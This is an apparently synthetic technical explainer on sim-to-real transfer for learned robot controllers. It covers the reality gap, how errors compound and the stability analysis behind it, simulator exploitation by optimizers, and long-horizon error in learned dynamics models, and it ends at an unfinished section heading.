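# Sim-to-real transfer and the reliability of learned robot controllers: how small model errors compound in physical deployment

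## Learned controllers, simulators and the gap between them and reality

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, credits it with four-legged robots that cross rough ground, robot hands that manipulate objects and drones that have beaten human champions at racing. But no simulator copies the machine exactly, so the controller already has small errors when it starts running on the robot. Controllers derived from human demonstrations, or from a neural network's model of how the robot moves, have small errors too. Many of these errors fade within a fraction of a second, but some grow until the robot falls, and an error's size at one moment is a poor predictor of whether it will fade or grow.

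### The control loop

A robot controller runs in a loop. It reads the sensors, computes an action and sends it to the motors, and the robot and its surroundings move to a new state. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. The dynamics are the rule that determines how the state changes under an action.

Spot, the four-legged robot that Boston Dynamics sells, makes a convenient running example, because Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, describe every layer of its loop. Their policy runs at 50 Hz, which gives it one decision every 20 milliseconds. Its input is 48 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, the commanded speed and turning rate, the angle and speed of each of the 12 joints, and the policy's own previous action. Its output is 12 numbers, which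 set a target angle for each joint. A much simpler controller then converts each target into a motor torque:

$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q$ is the joint's angle and $\dot q$ is its speed. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the last acts like a damper that resists motion. In the simulator, this lower layer updates at 200 Hz, or four times per policy decision.

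A rollout is one run of a policy from start to end, and its horizon is the number of control steps it contains. Spot's training episodes last up to 20 seconds, a horizon of up to 1,000 steps. The policy works in closed loop, meaning that each action depends on the latest observation, so if a foot slips, the next action can respond. A robot that plays back stored actions without reading its sensors works in open loop and can't correct for the slip. Real machines usually mix the two. Spot's joint targets stay fixed for the 20 milliseconds between decisions, whatever happens to the body, while the spring-and-damper law keeps reacting at each joint.

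### Three ways to learn a controller

In reinforcement learning, a training program lets the policy act, scores the result with a numerical reward and adjusts the network to raise the expected total. Spot's reward increases when the robot matches the commanded velocity and decreases for faults such as slipping feet. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that learning a stable gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which on hardware would mean months of continuous operation and repeated falls. Nearly all learned walking starts in simulation because a simulator can run thousands of robots in parallel and faster than real time.

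Engineers can also replace the hand-written simulator with a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. A controller can plan directly with such a model by trying many candidate action sequences in it at every control step, executing the first action of the best one, and planning again from the new observation. The model can also be used to train a policy, as with the Robotic World Model, built for the quadruped ANYmal D. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes this model as a network that reads the last 32 states and joint commands, predicts the next 45-number state, and uses that prediction as input for the following step. The policy is trained on imagined rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking.

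Such a model's one-step error is its error on a single prediction from a true, recorded state. It is easy to measure and most developers report it, but only the first of the 100 predicted steps starts from a true state.

Behaviour cloning learns from demonstrations and needs no simulator or reward. An expert steers the robot through the task, and supervised learning trains a network, the policy, to reproduce the expert's action from each recorded observation. One-step error is the difference between the policy's action and the expert's on a recorded observation. When the policy controls the robot, its slightly wrong actions lead to observations that may not be in the recordings.

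### The reality gap and the performance gap

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is how far a simulator's dynamics and sensor readings differ from the real ones. The performance gap is the difference between a particular policy's scores in simulation and on the robot.

They define the dynamics part of the reality gap as

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

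where $s$ is a state, $a$ an action, $T(\cdot \mid s,a)$ the probability distribution over the next state, and $D$ some measure of how much two distributions differ. In words: put the simulator and the robot in the same state, apply the same action, compare where each goes next, and average over the states and actions that occur in reality. The perception part has the same form, with sensor readings in place of next states. The performance gap of a policy $\pi$ is

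$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\big|$$

where $J$ is the expected return, the sum of rewards over a rollout with later rewards discounted.

$G_{\text{dyn}}$ averages over single steps, while $G_{\text{perf}}$ compares whole closed-loop rollouts, so a small value of one does not guarantee a small value of the other. An average can be small even when the errors fall on the steps that matter most. For example, the ANYmal in Singh's data trots with a stride of 27 control steps, and in a trot the feet land twice per stride. A simulator could be badly wrong at those two landings, perfect at all the other steps, and still have a low average error.

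A large modelling error may also leave the performance gap small, either because the policy corrects the error at every step before it does harm or because the error affects something the reward ignores. A policy that falls over immediately in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero. Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of sim-to-real transfer as minimizing this gap. Taken literally, that aim would accept the falling policy, so reports of the gap should also give the policy's return in reality.

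Control engineers have long known that models can look alike and behave differently once a loop closes around them. A textbook example comes from Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, and JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* gives its three systems as

$$P_1 = \frac{100}{s+1}, \qquad P_2 = \frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2}, \qquad P_3 = \frac{100}{s-1}$$

These are transfer functions, a shorthand for linear differential equations (the $s$ is a variable of the notation, unrelated to the state). $P_1$ settles to a steady value with a time constant of one second. $P_2$ is the same system with two extra lags of 25 milliseconds each, which a slow motor might add. $P_3$ is unstable, so its output grows without bound unless a controller stabilizes it.

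When all three receive a constant input in open loop, the outputs of $P_1$ and $P_2$ never differ by more than about 5% of their final value, while the output of $P_3$ grows without limit. In closed loop, the input is instead the difference between the desired output and the actual one. $P_1$ then settles at 0.99 of the target within about 50 milliseconds, and $P_3$ settles just as fast at 1.01 because the feedback stabilizes it. $P_2$ oscillates at roughly 7 Hz, with an amplitude that doubles about every half second.

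An engineer who checked a simulator by replaying the same inputs on the robot would therefore accept $P_1$ as a model of $P_2$ and reject it as a model of $P_3$. Both decisions would be wrong for this controller. Åström (2019), in the lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals*, advises comparing closed-loop responses instead. Feedback amplifies the difference between $P_1$ and $P_2$ but nearly eliminates the difference between $P_1$ and $P_3$, so the claim in the survey *Physical AI* (2026) that a gap of any kind "is amplified in closed loop" is not true in general.

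Learned simulators can likewise become more accurate without producing better controllers. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released Robotic World Model on data from a separate physics model of the robot. All 18 predicted that model's physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Policies trained with the original walked in the physics model, but those trained with 13 of the 18 fine-tuned copies failed. This makes it hard to treat better prediction as a proxy for better control. However, Singh tested only one gait on flat ground and used a simulation in place of a real robot, so the result doesn't measure the gap between simulation and hardware.

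Aljalbout and colleagues also review work in which models that were most accurate near high-reward behaviour did better than models that were equally accurate everywhere. In the work they review, tuning a simulator's parameters for control performance also did better than planning with the most likely parameters.

### Where the reality gap comes from

The same survey traces the gap to dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

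Dynamics covers everything physical that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. Contact is most often blamed. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) points out that robots often have soft feet, which most simulators model as rigid. Friction also varies with speed and surface in ways that a single coefficient cannot capture. Simulators rarely include the drop in battery voltage under heavy load, which reduces the torque that the motors can deliver. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) fitted their simulator of ANYmal closely to the recorded motion of its joints, but a running policy that reached about 4 m/s in simulation peaked near 3 m/s on the robot because the battery hit its limit of 32 amperes. Miller and colleagues also left the limits of the power supply out of their model of Spot, and at high speed the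 real legs swung forward more slowly than the simulated ones.

The Mini Pupper 2, a $300 quadruped, is a clear example of a sensing problem. Its motor sensors measure only position, but the policy trained for it in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus, 2026) also takes joint speeds as input. Speed can be estimated from successive positions, but at 25 readings a second this multiplies any change in the position error by 25. Position noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 radians became speed noise of 3.17 radians per second. When the researchers injected noise into the policy's joint inputs, noise above about 0.2 spoiled the gait more than deleting those inputs altogether. They ended up running the legs open loop, using real sensor readings only for the body's rotation and tilt.

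Actuation turns the policy's command into torque at the joint. Most simulators model a motor as delivering the requested torque instantly, but a real motor lags, and its built-in software may alter the signal. Bjelonic and colleagues note that motor drives often smooth the measured joint speed with filters that cut off at frequencies as low as 25 to 50 Hz. The damping term in the torque law uses this filtered speed, so the damping is delayed. Manufacturers seldom give access to this software, and the person who writes the simulator may not know the filter exists.

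A policy that the same group trained for ANYmal without any model of the motors lost control within about three seconds of walking forward, and a crane had to catch the robot. When the group added the motors' behaviour to the simulator and kept everything else the same, the robot walked steadily. The policy that could not walk forward could still turn on the spot, so the performance gap for the same simulator and policy can be large on one task and tolerable on another.

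System design covers communication delays, safety cut-offs and the rates at which different programs run. Miller and colleagues modelled a delay of 5 milliseconds on Spot, a quarter of one control step. Weddington and colleagues measured 76 milliseconds on the Mini Pupper, which is almost four steps at 50 Hz, so the robot has moved by the time each action takes effect. For legged robots, actuator dynamics and communication delay are probably the first places to look, because *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) names them as the predominant causes of failed transfer.

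The effects of mismatched control rates are harder to predict. Aljalbout and colleagues list instability as the typical symptom, but *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports that a policy trained at 50 Hz for the Unitree Go1 quadruped produced a more agile and stable walk when run at 100 Hz on the robot, though this was apparently judged by eye.

*Physical AI* divides the subject differently, adding what it calls an objective gap, in which a robot meets the simulator's criterion for success without succeeding at the real task. In its example, a robot pushes a part into a hole, and the simulator counts a success once the part reaches the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. Better physics alone would not fix that, because the error is in the scoring rule.

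### Why optimization exploits simulator errors

Training steers a controller toward simulator errors that make a motion look faster or safer than it is. The optimizer keeps whatever raises the simulated return, and exploiting such an error raises it just as well as real skill does.

Suppose ten gaits would each carry a robot at 3 m/s in reality, and the simulator independently overestimates or underestimates each speed by 0.5 m/s with equal probability. The simulator is right on average, but there is a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that it overrates at least one gait. The optimizer will then pick an overrated gait, which reaches 3.5 m/s in simulation but only 3 m/s on the robot. A neural network can produce far more than ten behaviours, which gives the optimizer more chances to find an overrated one.

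Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias and prove that it is never negative. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\xi$ for physical quantities such as mass and friction, whose true values are uncertain. Let $\hat J_n(\theta)$ be the policy's average return over $n$ simulators with randomly drawn $\xi$. Then

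$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0$$

The left-hand term is the average return reported in training, and the right-hand term is the highest true expected return of any policy. For any draw of simulators, the maximum of $\hat J_n$ is at least as large as $\hat J_n$ at any fixed $\theta$. Taking expectations, the average maximum is at least the true expected return of that $\theta$. Since this holds for every $\theta$, it holds for the best one. On average, the bias cannot increase as $n$ grows, which is one reason to train across many varied simulators.

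The proof assumes that the draws of $\xi$ come from the same distribution as the real robot's parameters. A simulator with a systematic fault, such as too little grip everywhere, could just as well underestimate every policy's performance.

Simulators can overstate how much torque a motor produces at high speed. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, so the faster it turns, the less torque it can produce. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, trained one policy for their 36.5 kg robot BlackPanther2 in a simulator that modeled this limit, and another in a simulator that allowed full torque up to the motors' top speed. They then ran both in a different simulator with realistic constraints. The policy trained with full torque relied on torque that the motors cannot produce. It reached 11.0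 m/s, compared with 12.4 m/s for the other policy, and its body pitched and rolled about 21% more by the researchers' measure.

Their comparison with earlier running robots shows the same pattern. In every case with both figures, the top speed is higher in simulation than outdoors: 5.7 m/s against 3.9, 6.7 against 4.1, 6.5 against 5.9, and 12.4 against 11.65 for BlackPanther2. Optimistic simulators would produce this gap, but so would cautious outdoor testing, and BlackPanther2 reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill, faster than its top speed in simulation.

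A learned simulator has its own errors that the optimizer can exploit. Singh found from the released code of the Robotic World Model that a separate network predicts whether the robot has fallen, and that the developers trained this network only on recorded states, never on states the model imagined. The recording they released with the model contains no falls. In an imagined rollout, a fall happens only if this network predicts one, so a policy that reaches states where the prediction fails can keep collecting reward for walking after a real robot would have fallen.

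## How an error grows or fades from one step to the next

An error in a simulator, a learned model or a policy leaves the robot in a slightly different state from the intended one after one control step. The next step starts from that state and adds its own error. Whether the robot stays near its intended path depends on how much of the earlier deviation remains after each step.

### Three regimes

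Let $e(t)$ be the distance, after $t$ steps, between the robot's actual state and the state it would have reached without errors. Suppose every step multiplies the existing error by a factor $a$ and adds a new error $\varepsilon$:

$$e(t+1) = a\,e(t) + \varepsilon$$

If the robot starts without error, then $e(1)=\varepsilon$, $e(2)=\varepsilon+a\varepsilon$ and $e(3)=\varepsilon+a\varepsilon+a^2\varepsilon$. After $T$ steps,

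$$e(T) = \varepsilon\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{T-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{a^T-1}{a-1}$$

The fraction applies when $a$ is not 1. When $a=1$, the sum is simply $T\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives these errors:

| Factor $a$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

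At $a=0.9$, the error levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-a)=0.1$, where each step removes as much error as it adds. At $a=1$, past errors don't fade, so the total grows linearly. At $a=1.1$, the total grows exponentially, and by step 50 the first step's error has grown from 0.01 to 1.07. Researchers use the term "compounding error" when the error over a whole rollout exceeds the one-step error because each mistake changes the states that follow.

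Spot's control loop runs fifty steps in one second. After ten steps, the three cases are still within a factor of three of each other, so the difference is easy to miss in a short test.

A more accurate model or policy lowers $\varepsilon$, and every entry in the table falls in proportion. But at $a=1.1$, halving $\varepsilon$ means the error takes only about seven more steps to reach the same size. At 50 steps, lowering $a$ from 1.1 to 0.9 reduces the error slightly more than cutting $\varepsilon$ a hundredfold.

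In the table, every new error pushes in the same direction. Random errors partly cancel, so after 50 steps their typical total is about 0.07 at $a=1$, instead of 0.5. At $a=1.1$ it is still about 2.6, because the earliest errors have grown too large for later ones to offset.

A real robot's state has dozens of components, and $a$ varies with the state and with the direction of the error. A cautious generalization uses Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on how far a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. Let $L_s$ and $L_a$ be the limits for the dynamics with respect to the state and the action, and $L_\pi$ the limit for the expert's policy. A learned policy's action then differs from the expert's for two reasons. The policy makes an error of its own, at most $\varepsilon$, and it acts from a displaced state, for which even the expert's action would differ by up to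 $L_\pi e(t)$. Together these give

$$e(t+1) \le (L_s + L_a L_\pi)\,e(t) + L_a\,\varepsilon$$

*SegDiff* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, uses a bound of this form. If the constant in brackets is below 1, the error stays bounded. If it is above 1, the bound allows exponential growth but doesn't prove that it happens.

### Feedback can remove instability or create it

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from the simplest case, a linear system $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ with state $x$ and action $u$. Open-loop stability means that errors fade without a feedback controller. Here, this requires every eigenvalue of the matrix $A$ to be smaller than 1 in magnitude. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches the state along a particular direction. Closed-loop stability means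 that errors fade when a controller chooses each action from the current state. If the controller uses the rule $u=Kx$, the same condition applies to the eigenvalues of $A+BK$.

Feedback can make an error shrink that would otherwise grow, as in the one-variable system $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$, where the robot should stay at $x=0$. With no action, a displacement of 0.01 grows to 1.17 in 50 steps. With the rule $u=-0.3x$, the displacement is multiplied by $1.1-0.3=0.8$ at each step and shrinks to almost zero. The rule doesn't require an accurate model, since any gain between 0.1 and 2.1 would stabilize the system. But the motor must be strong enough. If it can't deliver more than 0.05, a displacement beyond $x=0.5$ keeps growing even at full force.

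The system $x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t$ is stable when left alone, and an expert lets it settle by applying $u=0$. Suppose a network trained on the expert's recordings learns $u=+0.2x$ instead. If $x$ stays within 0.01 of zero in the recordings, the learned action is wrong by at most 0.002 on them. But in closed loop, the learned controller multiplies $x$ by 1.1 at each step, so a displacement that would have faded under the expert grows without limit.

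The Lipschitz bound is the same for the helpful rule and a harmful one with the opposite sign, because it ignores signs. For the first example it gives $1.1+0.3=1.4$, while the true factor is 0.8. *SegDiff* argues that its method, which executes long segments of motion without feedback, slows the growth of errors because $L_s$ is smaller than $L_s+L_aL_\pi$. But these are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee slower growth. In the first example, removing the feedback raises the true factor from 0.8 to 1.1.

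Stability is therefore a property of a controller and a machine together. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs two linear systems, each with two state variables, and a controller for each system. Each system is stable both without control and with its own controller. If the controllers are swapped, one of the variables in each system more than doubles at every step. Likewise, a policy that stabilizes a simulator may destabilize the robot. The loop's stability margin is how much the robot can differ from the simulator before that happens.

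Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on a stable system they had designed to make imitation hard. Sending zero or random actions caused larger errors than the learned policies at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both methods eventually did better than every learned policy in the comparison. They proved conditions under which imitation must fail in this way.

Feedback also carries sensor errors into the motion, and weakening the feedback can make the resulting error larger. Suppose the sensor in the first example always reads 0.01 too high. The rule $u=-0.3x$ then puts an error of 0.003 into each action, and the state settles 0.015 away from zero. The gentler rule $u=-0.11x$ puts in an error of only 0.0011, but it corrects so slowly that the state settles 0.11 away, about seven times as far.

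*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports a similar reversal in policies for simulated manipulation. Some policies seemed to resist a persistent reading error in open loop, but none still did in closed loop. Among 16 diffusion policies (networks that produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers), those whose actions responded least to reading errors in open loop also succeeded least often in closed loop, even with perfect readings (rank correlation 0.93). A policy that responds weakly to a reading is less affected by errors in that reading, but it also corrects its own mistakes slowly.

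### Comparing two runs

A robot in motion has no fixed state to return to, so it makes more sense to compare two runs of the same system. Incremental stability means that nearby trajectories draw together, so that the effect of a disturbance fades. Zhang and colleagues use a precise version called exponential incremental input-to-state stability, or EISS. A system has this property if there are constants $C\ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1 such that, for any two starting states and any two sequences of actions,

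$$\|x_t - x'_t\| \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| \;+\; C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|$$

The left side is the distance between the two runs at step $t$. The first term on the right is the effect of starting in different states, which shrinks by the factor $\rho$ at every step. The sum is the effect of different actions. The effect of a difference at step $k$ has had $t-1-k$ further steps to fade, so the latest difference counts most and old ones hardly count. When the definition is applied to a closed loop, $u$ is a disturbance added to the policy's action.

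If both runs start in the same state and their actions never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the distance between them can't exceed $C\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is the 0.1 in the table.

The constant $C$ allows an error to grow before it fades, which can happen in a system with only two variables. Suppose a joint's speed error $v$ shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, while its angle error $p$ follows $p(t+1)=0.9\,p(t)+v(t)$. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so the system is stable. Even so, a single speed error of 0.01 produces an angle error that climbs to 0.039 over nine steps before it declines. A new speed error of 0.01 at every step drives the angle error toward 1.0, ten times the 0.1 it would approach if each new error only shrank by a factor of 0.9 per step.

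No one can check every pair of runs by simulation. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (2016) gives the standard alternative, which is to find a Lyapunov function. This function is a measure of the two runs' states that is small only when the states are close and that decreases at every step.

### When contact begins or ends

The definitions so far suit smooth motion, but robots also make contact with objects. *Towards a Framework for Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation* (2021) points out that in tasks such as inserting a peg, stacking or pushing, the dynamics jump when contact begins or ends and are continuous otherwise. A peg lowered a fraction of a millimetre off target may land on the rim instead of entering the hole, so a small error can lead to a very different outcome.

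In *Decoupled limbs yield differentiable trajectory outcomes through intermittent contact*, Pace and Burden (2016) show how abruptly nearby states can separate in a model of a trotting robot with rigid legs. If the front and rear feet land at exactly the same moment, the body stops rotating. If either foot lands even slightly earlier, the body rotates after the impact at a speed that does not approach zero as the time difference does. Two states that are arbitrarily close before landing are therefore a fixed distance apart afterwards, so no finite factor $a$ describes how the error grows in that step.

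The jump comes from a change in the order of contacts. As long as the order stays the same, the outcome varies smoothly with the starting state, which *Piecewise-differentiable trajectory outcomes in mechanical systems subject to unilateral constraints* (2016) describes as well known. Pace and Burden prove that the same holds across a change of order if the limbs are suitably decoupled, for example by soft, damped connections to the body. The factor is then finite, though it may still be large.

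Contact can also reduce errors. A bevelled hole guides a slightly misplaced peg to the centre, and pushing a box against a wall removes uncertainty about its distance from the wall.

### Walking is stable as a cycle

A walk alternates between landings and calmer phases, so the product of the factors over a whole stride matters more than any single factor. If each of the two landings in ANYmal's 27-step stride triples an error and each of the other 25 steps multiplies it by 0.9, the whole stride multiplies the error by $0.9^{25}\times 9 \approx 0.65$, and the gait recovers. If each landing quadruples the error instead, the product is about 1.15, and the error grows from stride to stride.

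A robot that fully recovers from a push may still never get back in step with an undisturbed copy of itself. Manchester and Slotine (2012) explain in *Transverse Contraction Criteria for Existence, Stability, and Robustness of a Limit Cycle* that two runs of the same cycle, one slightly ahead of the other, stay offset in time forever. A steady gait that sets its own timing therefore can't be incrementally stable in the sense above. The right notion is orbital stability, which requires the robot to return to the set of states that make up the cycle, but not to reach a particular state at a particular time.

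Comparing a simulation with a robot at equal clock times can show a large error even when both walk equally well. If their strides differ in length by 1%, they are half a stride apart after 50 strides.

Engineers usually test a cycle by recording the state once per stride, for example each time the left foot lands. The Poincaré map is the rule that takes one recorded state to the next. According to *Transverse Dynamics and Regions of Stability for Nonlinear Hybrid Limit Cycles* (2010), engineers commonly approximate this map by a matrix and check the matrix's eigenvalues.

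Tang and Manchester (2014), in *Transverse Contraction Criteria for Stability of Nonlinear Hybrid Limit Cycles*, use the rimless wheel as their example. It is a hub with spokes but no rim, and it rolls down a slope by landing on one spoke after another, as if on stiff legs. In the textbook version, with all the mass at the hub, each landing multiplies the speed by the cosine of the angle between neighbouring spokes. With eight spokes, this halves the square of the speed. The slope adds the same amount $c$ to that square between landings, so if $s_n$ is the squared speed just after landing $n$,

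$$s_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_n + c)$$

This is the recursion from the start of the section with $a=0.5$. As long as the wheel is fast enough to roll over each spoke, the effect of a push on $s$ halves at each landing. The wheel has no motor, sensors or controller, and the impacts make it stable.

If the real slope in this example adds 5% more than the model assumes, the wheel settles at a squared speed 5% higher and remains just as stable. For more complicated machines, Manchester and Slotine's method can prove that a stable cycle exists without locating it, which is useful because an uncertain model leaves its location uncertain. But orbital stability, as Tang and Manchester define it, only guarantees recovery from states within some distance of the cycle, so a hard enough shove can still knock the robot over.

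### Arms with position controllers

If a policy commands an arm's torques directly, a brief torque error leaves a frictionless joint turning slightly too fast, so the error in its angle grows at every step. Most learned manipulation policies avoid this by sending target positions to a lower-level controller. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) describes the usual controller, which adds a term that cancels gravity to the spring-and-damper law that Spot uses at its joints. Takegaki and Arimoto proved in 1981 that an arm under this controller settles at a fixed target from any starting position.

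If we treat the target position as the action, the arm behaves as a stable system. Suppose a joint covers 30% of the remaining distance to its target in each step, so that $q(t+1) = 0.7\,q(t) + 0.3\,q_{\text{target}}(t)$. If the target is wrong by 0.01 radians for one step, the joint is off by only 0.003 radians, and that error then shrinks by 30% per step. Zhang and colleagues rely on this effect when they treat position-controlled arms as open-loop stable. The position controller has time to move the joint toward each target because it runs much faster than the policy. In one robot hand that *Physical AI* describes, a planner chooses targets at 10 Hz and the position controller runs at 1,000 Hz.

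The controller's stiffness and damping determine how far a wrong target moves the arm. In simulation, Bronars and colleagues replayed the same motions through many controllers and added noise about as large as a trained policy's prediction error. Soft, heavily damped controllers still completed the task most of the time, while stiff ones failed completely. Policies trained for the soft controllers had larger prediction errors than those trained for stiff ones, yet succeeded more often.

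A stable low-level controller does not guarantee that the whole system is stable. On a real Franka arm, the same researchers found that stiff, heavily damped controllers followed smooth commands well but began to oscillate once a policy trained in simulation chose the targets. This is a hardware case of the earlier example, which combined a stable system with a harmful rule. Across all the controllers they tried, 21.8% of runs jittered when the policy ran at 100 Hz, compared with 5.0% at 10 Hz. They attribute the difference to the joints having time to settle between slower commands, so that the policy reacts less to brief, unfamiliar readings.

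In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether errors fade in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At many states, Goyal added an error of typical size to one action, replayed the following actions unchanged, and fitted a growth rate to the gap from the original run over 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the fitted rate at least halved the gap over those steps, and as unstable if it at least doubled the gap, provided the rate's sign was statistically clear. At most 5.5% of states were stable in any task. In a simple lifting task, none were stable, 21% were unstable, and the rest were neither. When the rate was fitted over 8 steps instead, 70% of states in that task were unstable, because the gap grew quickly and then levelled off.

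Letting the policy choose a new action at every step often stopped the confident growth in error but rarely turned it into confident shrinkage. This only weakly supports the assumption that the arm or the policy will absorb small errors. It also isn't evidence of runaway growth, since most states showed neither confident growth nor confident shrinkage over the longer window.

A properly working position controller could still produce this pattern. It pulls the arm towards its target, but it does not correct the position of a box that the arm has pushed to the wrong place. And if the policy commands movements relative to the previous target, one wrong command shifts all the later targets, so the gap opens and then persists, as it does when $a=1$. Goyal concludes that a single $\rho$ describes a whole task poorly, because errors may grow or fade at different rates when the arm is moving freely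 and when it is in contact.

### A bounded error can still cause a collision

Stability limits an error, but the limit can still be too large for the task. Suppose a gripper passes a shelf with 5 centimetres to spare, and each step adds an error of 1 centimetre towards the shelf. With $a=0.9$ the error never exceeds 10 centimetres, but the gripper still hits the shelf at the seventh step. With $a=1$ or $a=1.1$ it hits the shelf at the fifth step, only two steps earlier.

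For a clearance $d$, the EISS bound guarantees safety only if

$$\frac{C\varepsilon}{1-\rho} < d$$

With $C=1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the error per step would have to stay below half a centimetre. An unstable motion can be safe if it is short and the error per step is small. At $a=1.1$, errors of 1 millimetre per step add up to only 1.6 centimetres after ten steps.

The bound also does not establish whether the intended path is safe. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) gives the example $\dot x = -x + e^t$. Two runs that start at 0 and 1 are less than 0.01 apart after five time units, but both are near 74 and still growing at an increasing rate.

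## Prediction errors in learned dynamics models

The error recursion also applies inside a learned dynamics model, because the model makes long predictions by feeding each output back in as the next input. Planners that use the model and policies trained in it depend on these long predictions, but developers often train and test the model one step at a time.

### Running a model on its own output

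The training data for a one-step model $f$ are recorded triples of a state, an action and the next state. To predict $h$ steps ahead, a program applies $f$ repeatedly:

$$\hat s_{t+h} = f(\dots f(f(s_t, a_t), a_{t+1}) \dots, a_{t+h-1})$$

When a learned dynamics model takes a single state as input, only the first prediction in a rollout uses a recorded state, and each later prediction uses the one before it. The Robotic World Model takes 32 states as input, so imagined states gradually replace recorded ones. From the 33rd step onward, the input contains only imagined states, which is the case for 68 of the 100 steps in each imagined rollout.

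Errors also compound in models that predict camera images. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Ctrl-World, which generates video of a robot arm from three camera views, given the arm's planned motion. Ctrl-World reads six recent frames, generates the next five and adds them to its history, so after two rounds it is reading only generated frames. In training, every history was a clean recording. Small flaws in the generated frames therefore lead to larger ones, and within seconds a bowl on the table turns into a blob. The researchers argue that more recordings would not fix this, because recordings never contain the model's own mistakes.

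The inputs also drift because a new policy chooses different actions than the policy that collected the data did, so it reaches states that the recordings don't cover. This would happen even if every prediction were perfect.

*SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on quadrotor control, uses a ratio to separate compounding from ordinary inaccuracy. The ratio is the model's error when running on its own predictions divided by its error at the same step when given the true past states. If the ratio rises with the prediction horizon, feeding predictions back into the model is adding to the error.

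*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses the error recursion to bound the error of a long prediction, with the learned model's Lipschitz constant as the factor $a$. That constant may differ from the real robot's, so a model with a tiny one-step error can still predict growing deviations where the robot would settle.

### What shapes the error over long horizons

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) tested which features of a problem make long predictions fail. The main test system was linear, with three state variables and adjustable eigenvalues. When the eigenvalues were well below 1, the prediction error soon levelled off. Accuracy worsened quickly as the eigenvalues approached 1, and above 1 the error grew too fast to plot.

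Other changes mattered less. Random noise in the system raised the error but not its growth rate. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to as many as 81 had little effect on the growth rate, as long as the researchers limited the size of the dynamics matrix. They also compared model types on three simulated systems (a cart balancing a pole, a reaching arm and a quadrotor), and no type was the most accurate on all three. They then fitted models to recordings from two real robots, a 27-gram Crazyflie quadrotor and a walking Unitree A1 quadruped. They concluded that a system's underlying dynamics often affect long-horizon accuracy far more than the choice of model or training settings.

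The recursion predicts this result, but the clean evidence for it comes from the linear systems, because researchers can set their eigenvalues and cannot set those of a Unitree A1. The researchers also drew the effect of the actions in the linear systems at random for every trajectory, so no network could have learned it. When they removed the actions, the error fell about a hundredfold and its curve kept a similar shape.

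A flat error curve can be misleading because the predictions may no longer contain any information. Over long horizons, a model that always predicted zero was competitive with the trained networks. Lambert and colleagues note that the error usually levelled off after the predictions had become useless for control.

### From one-step error to the predicted return

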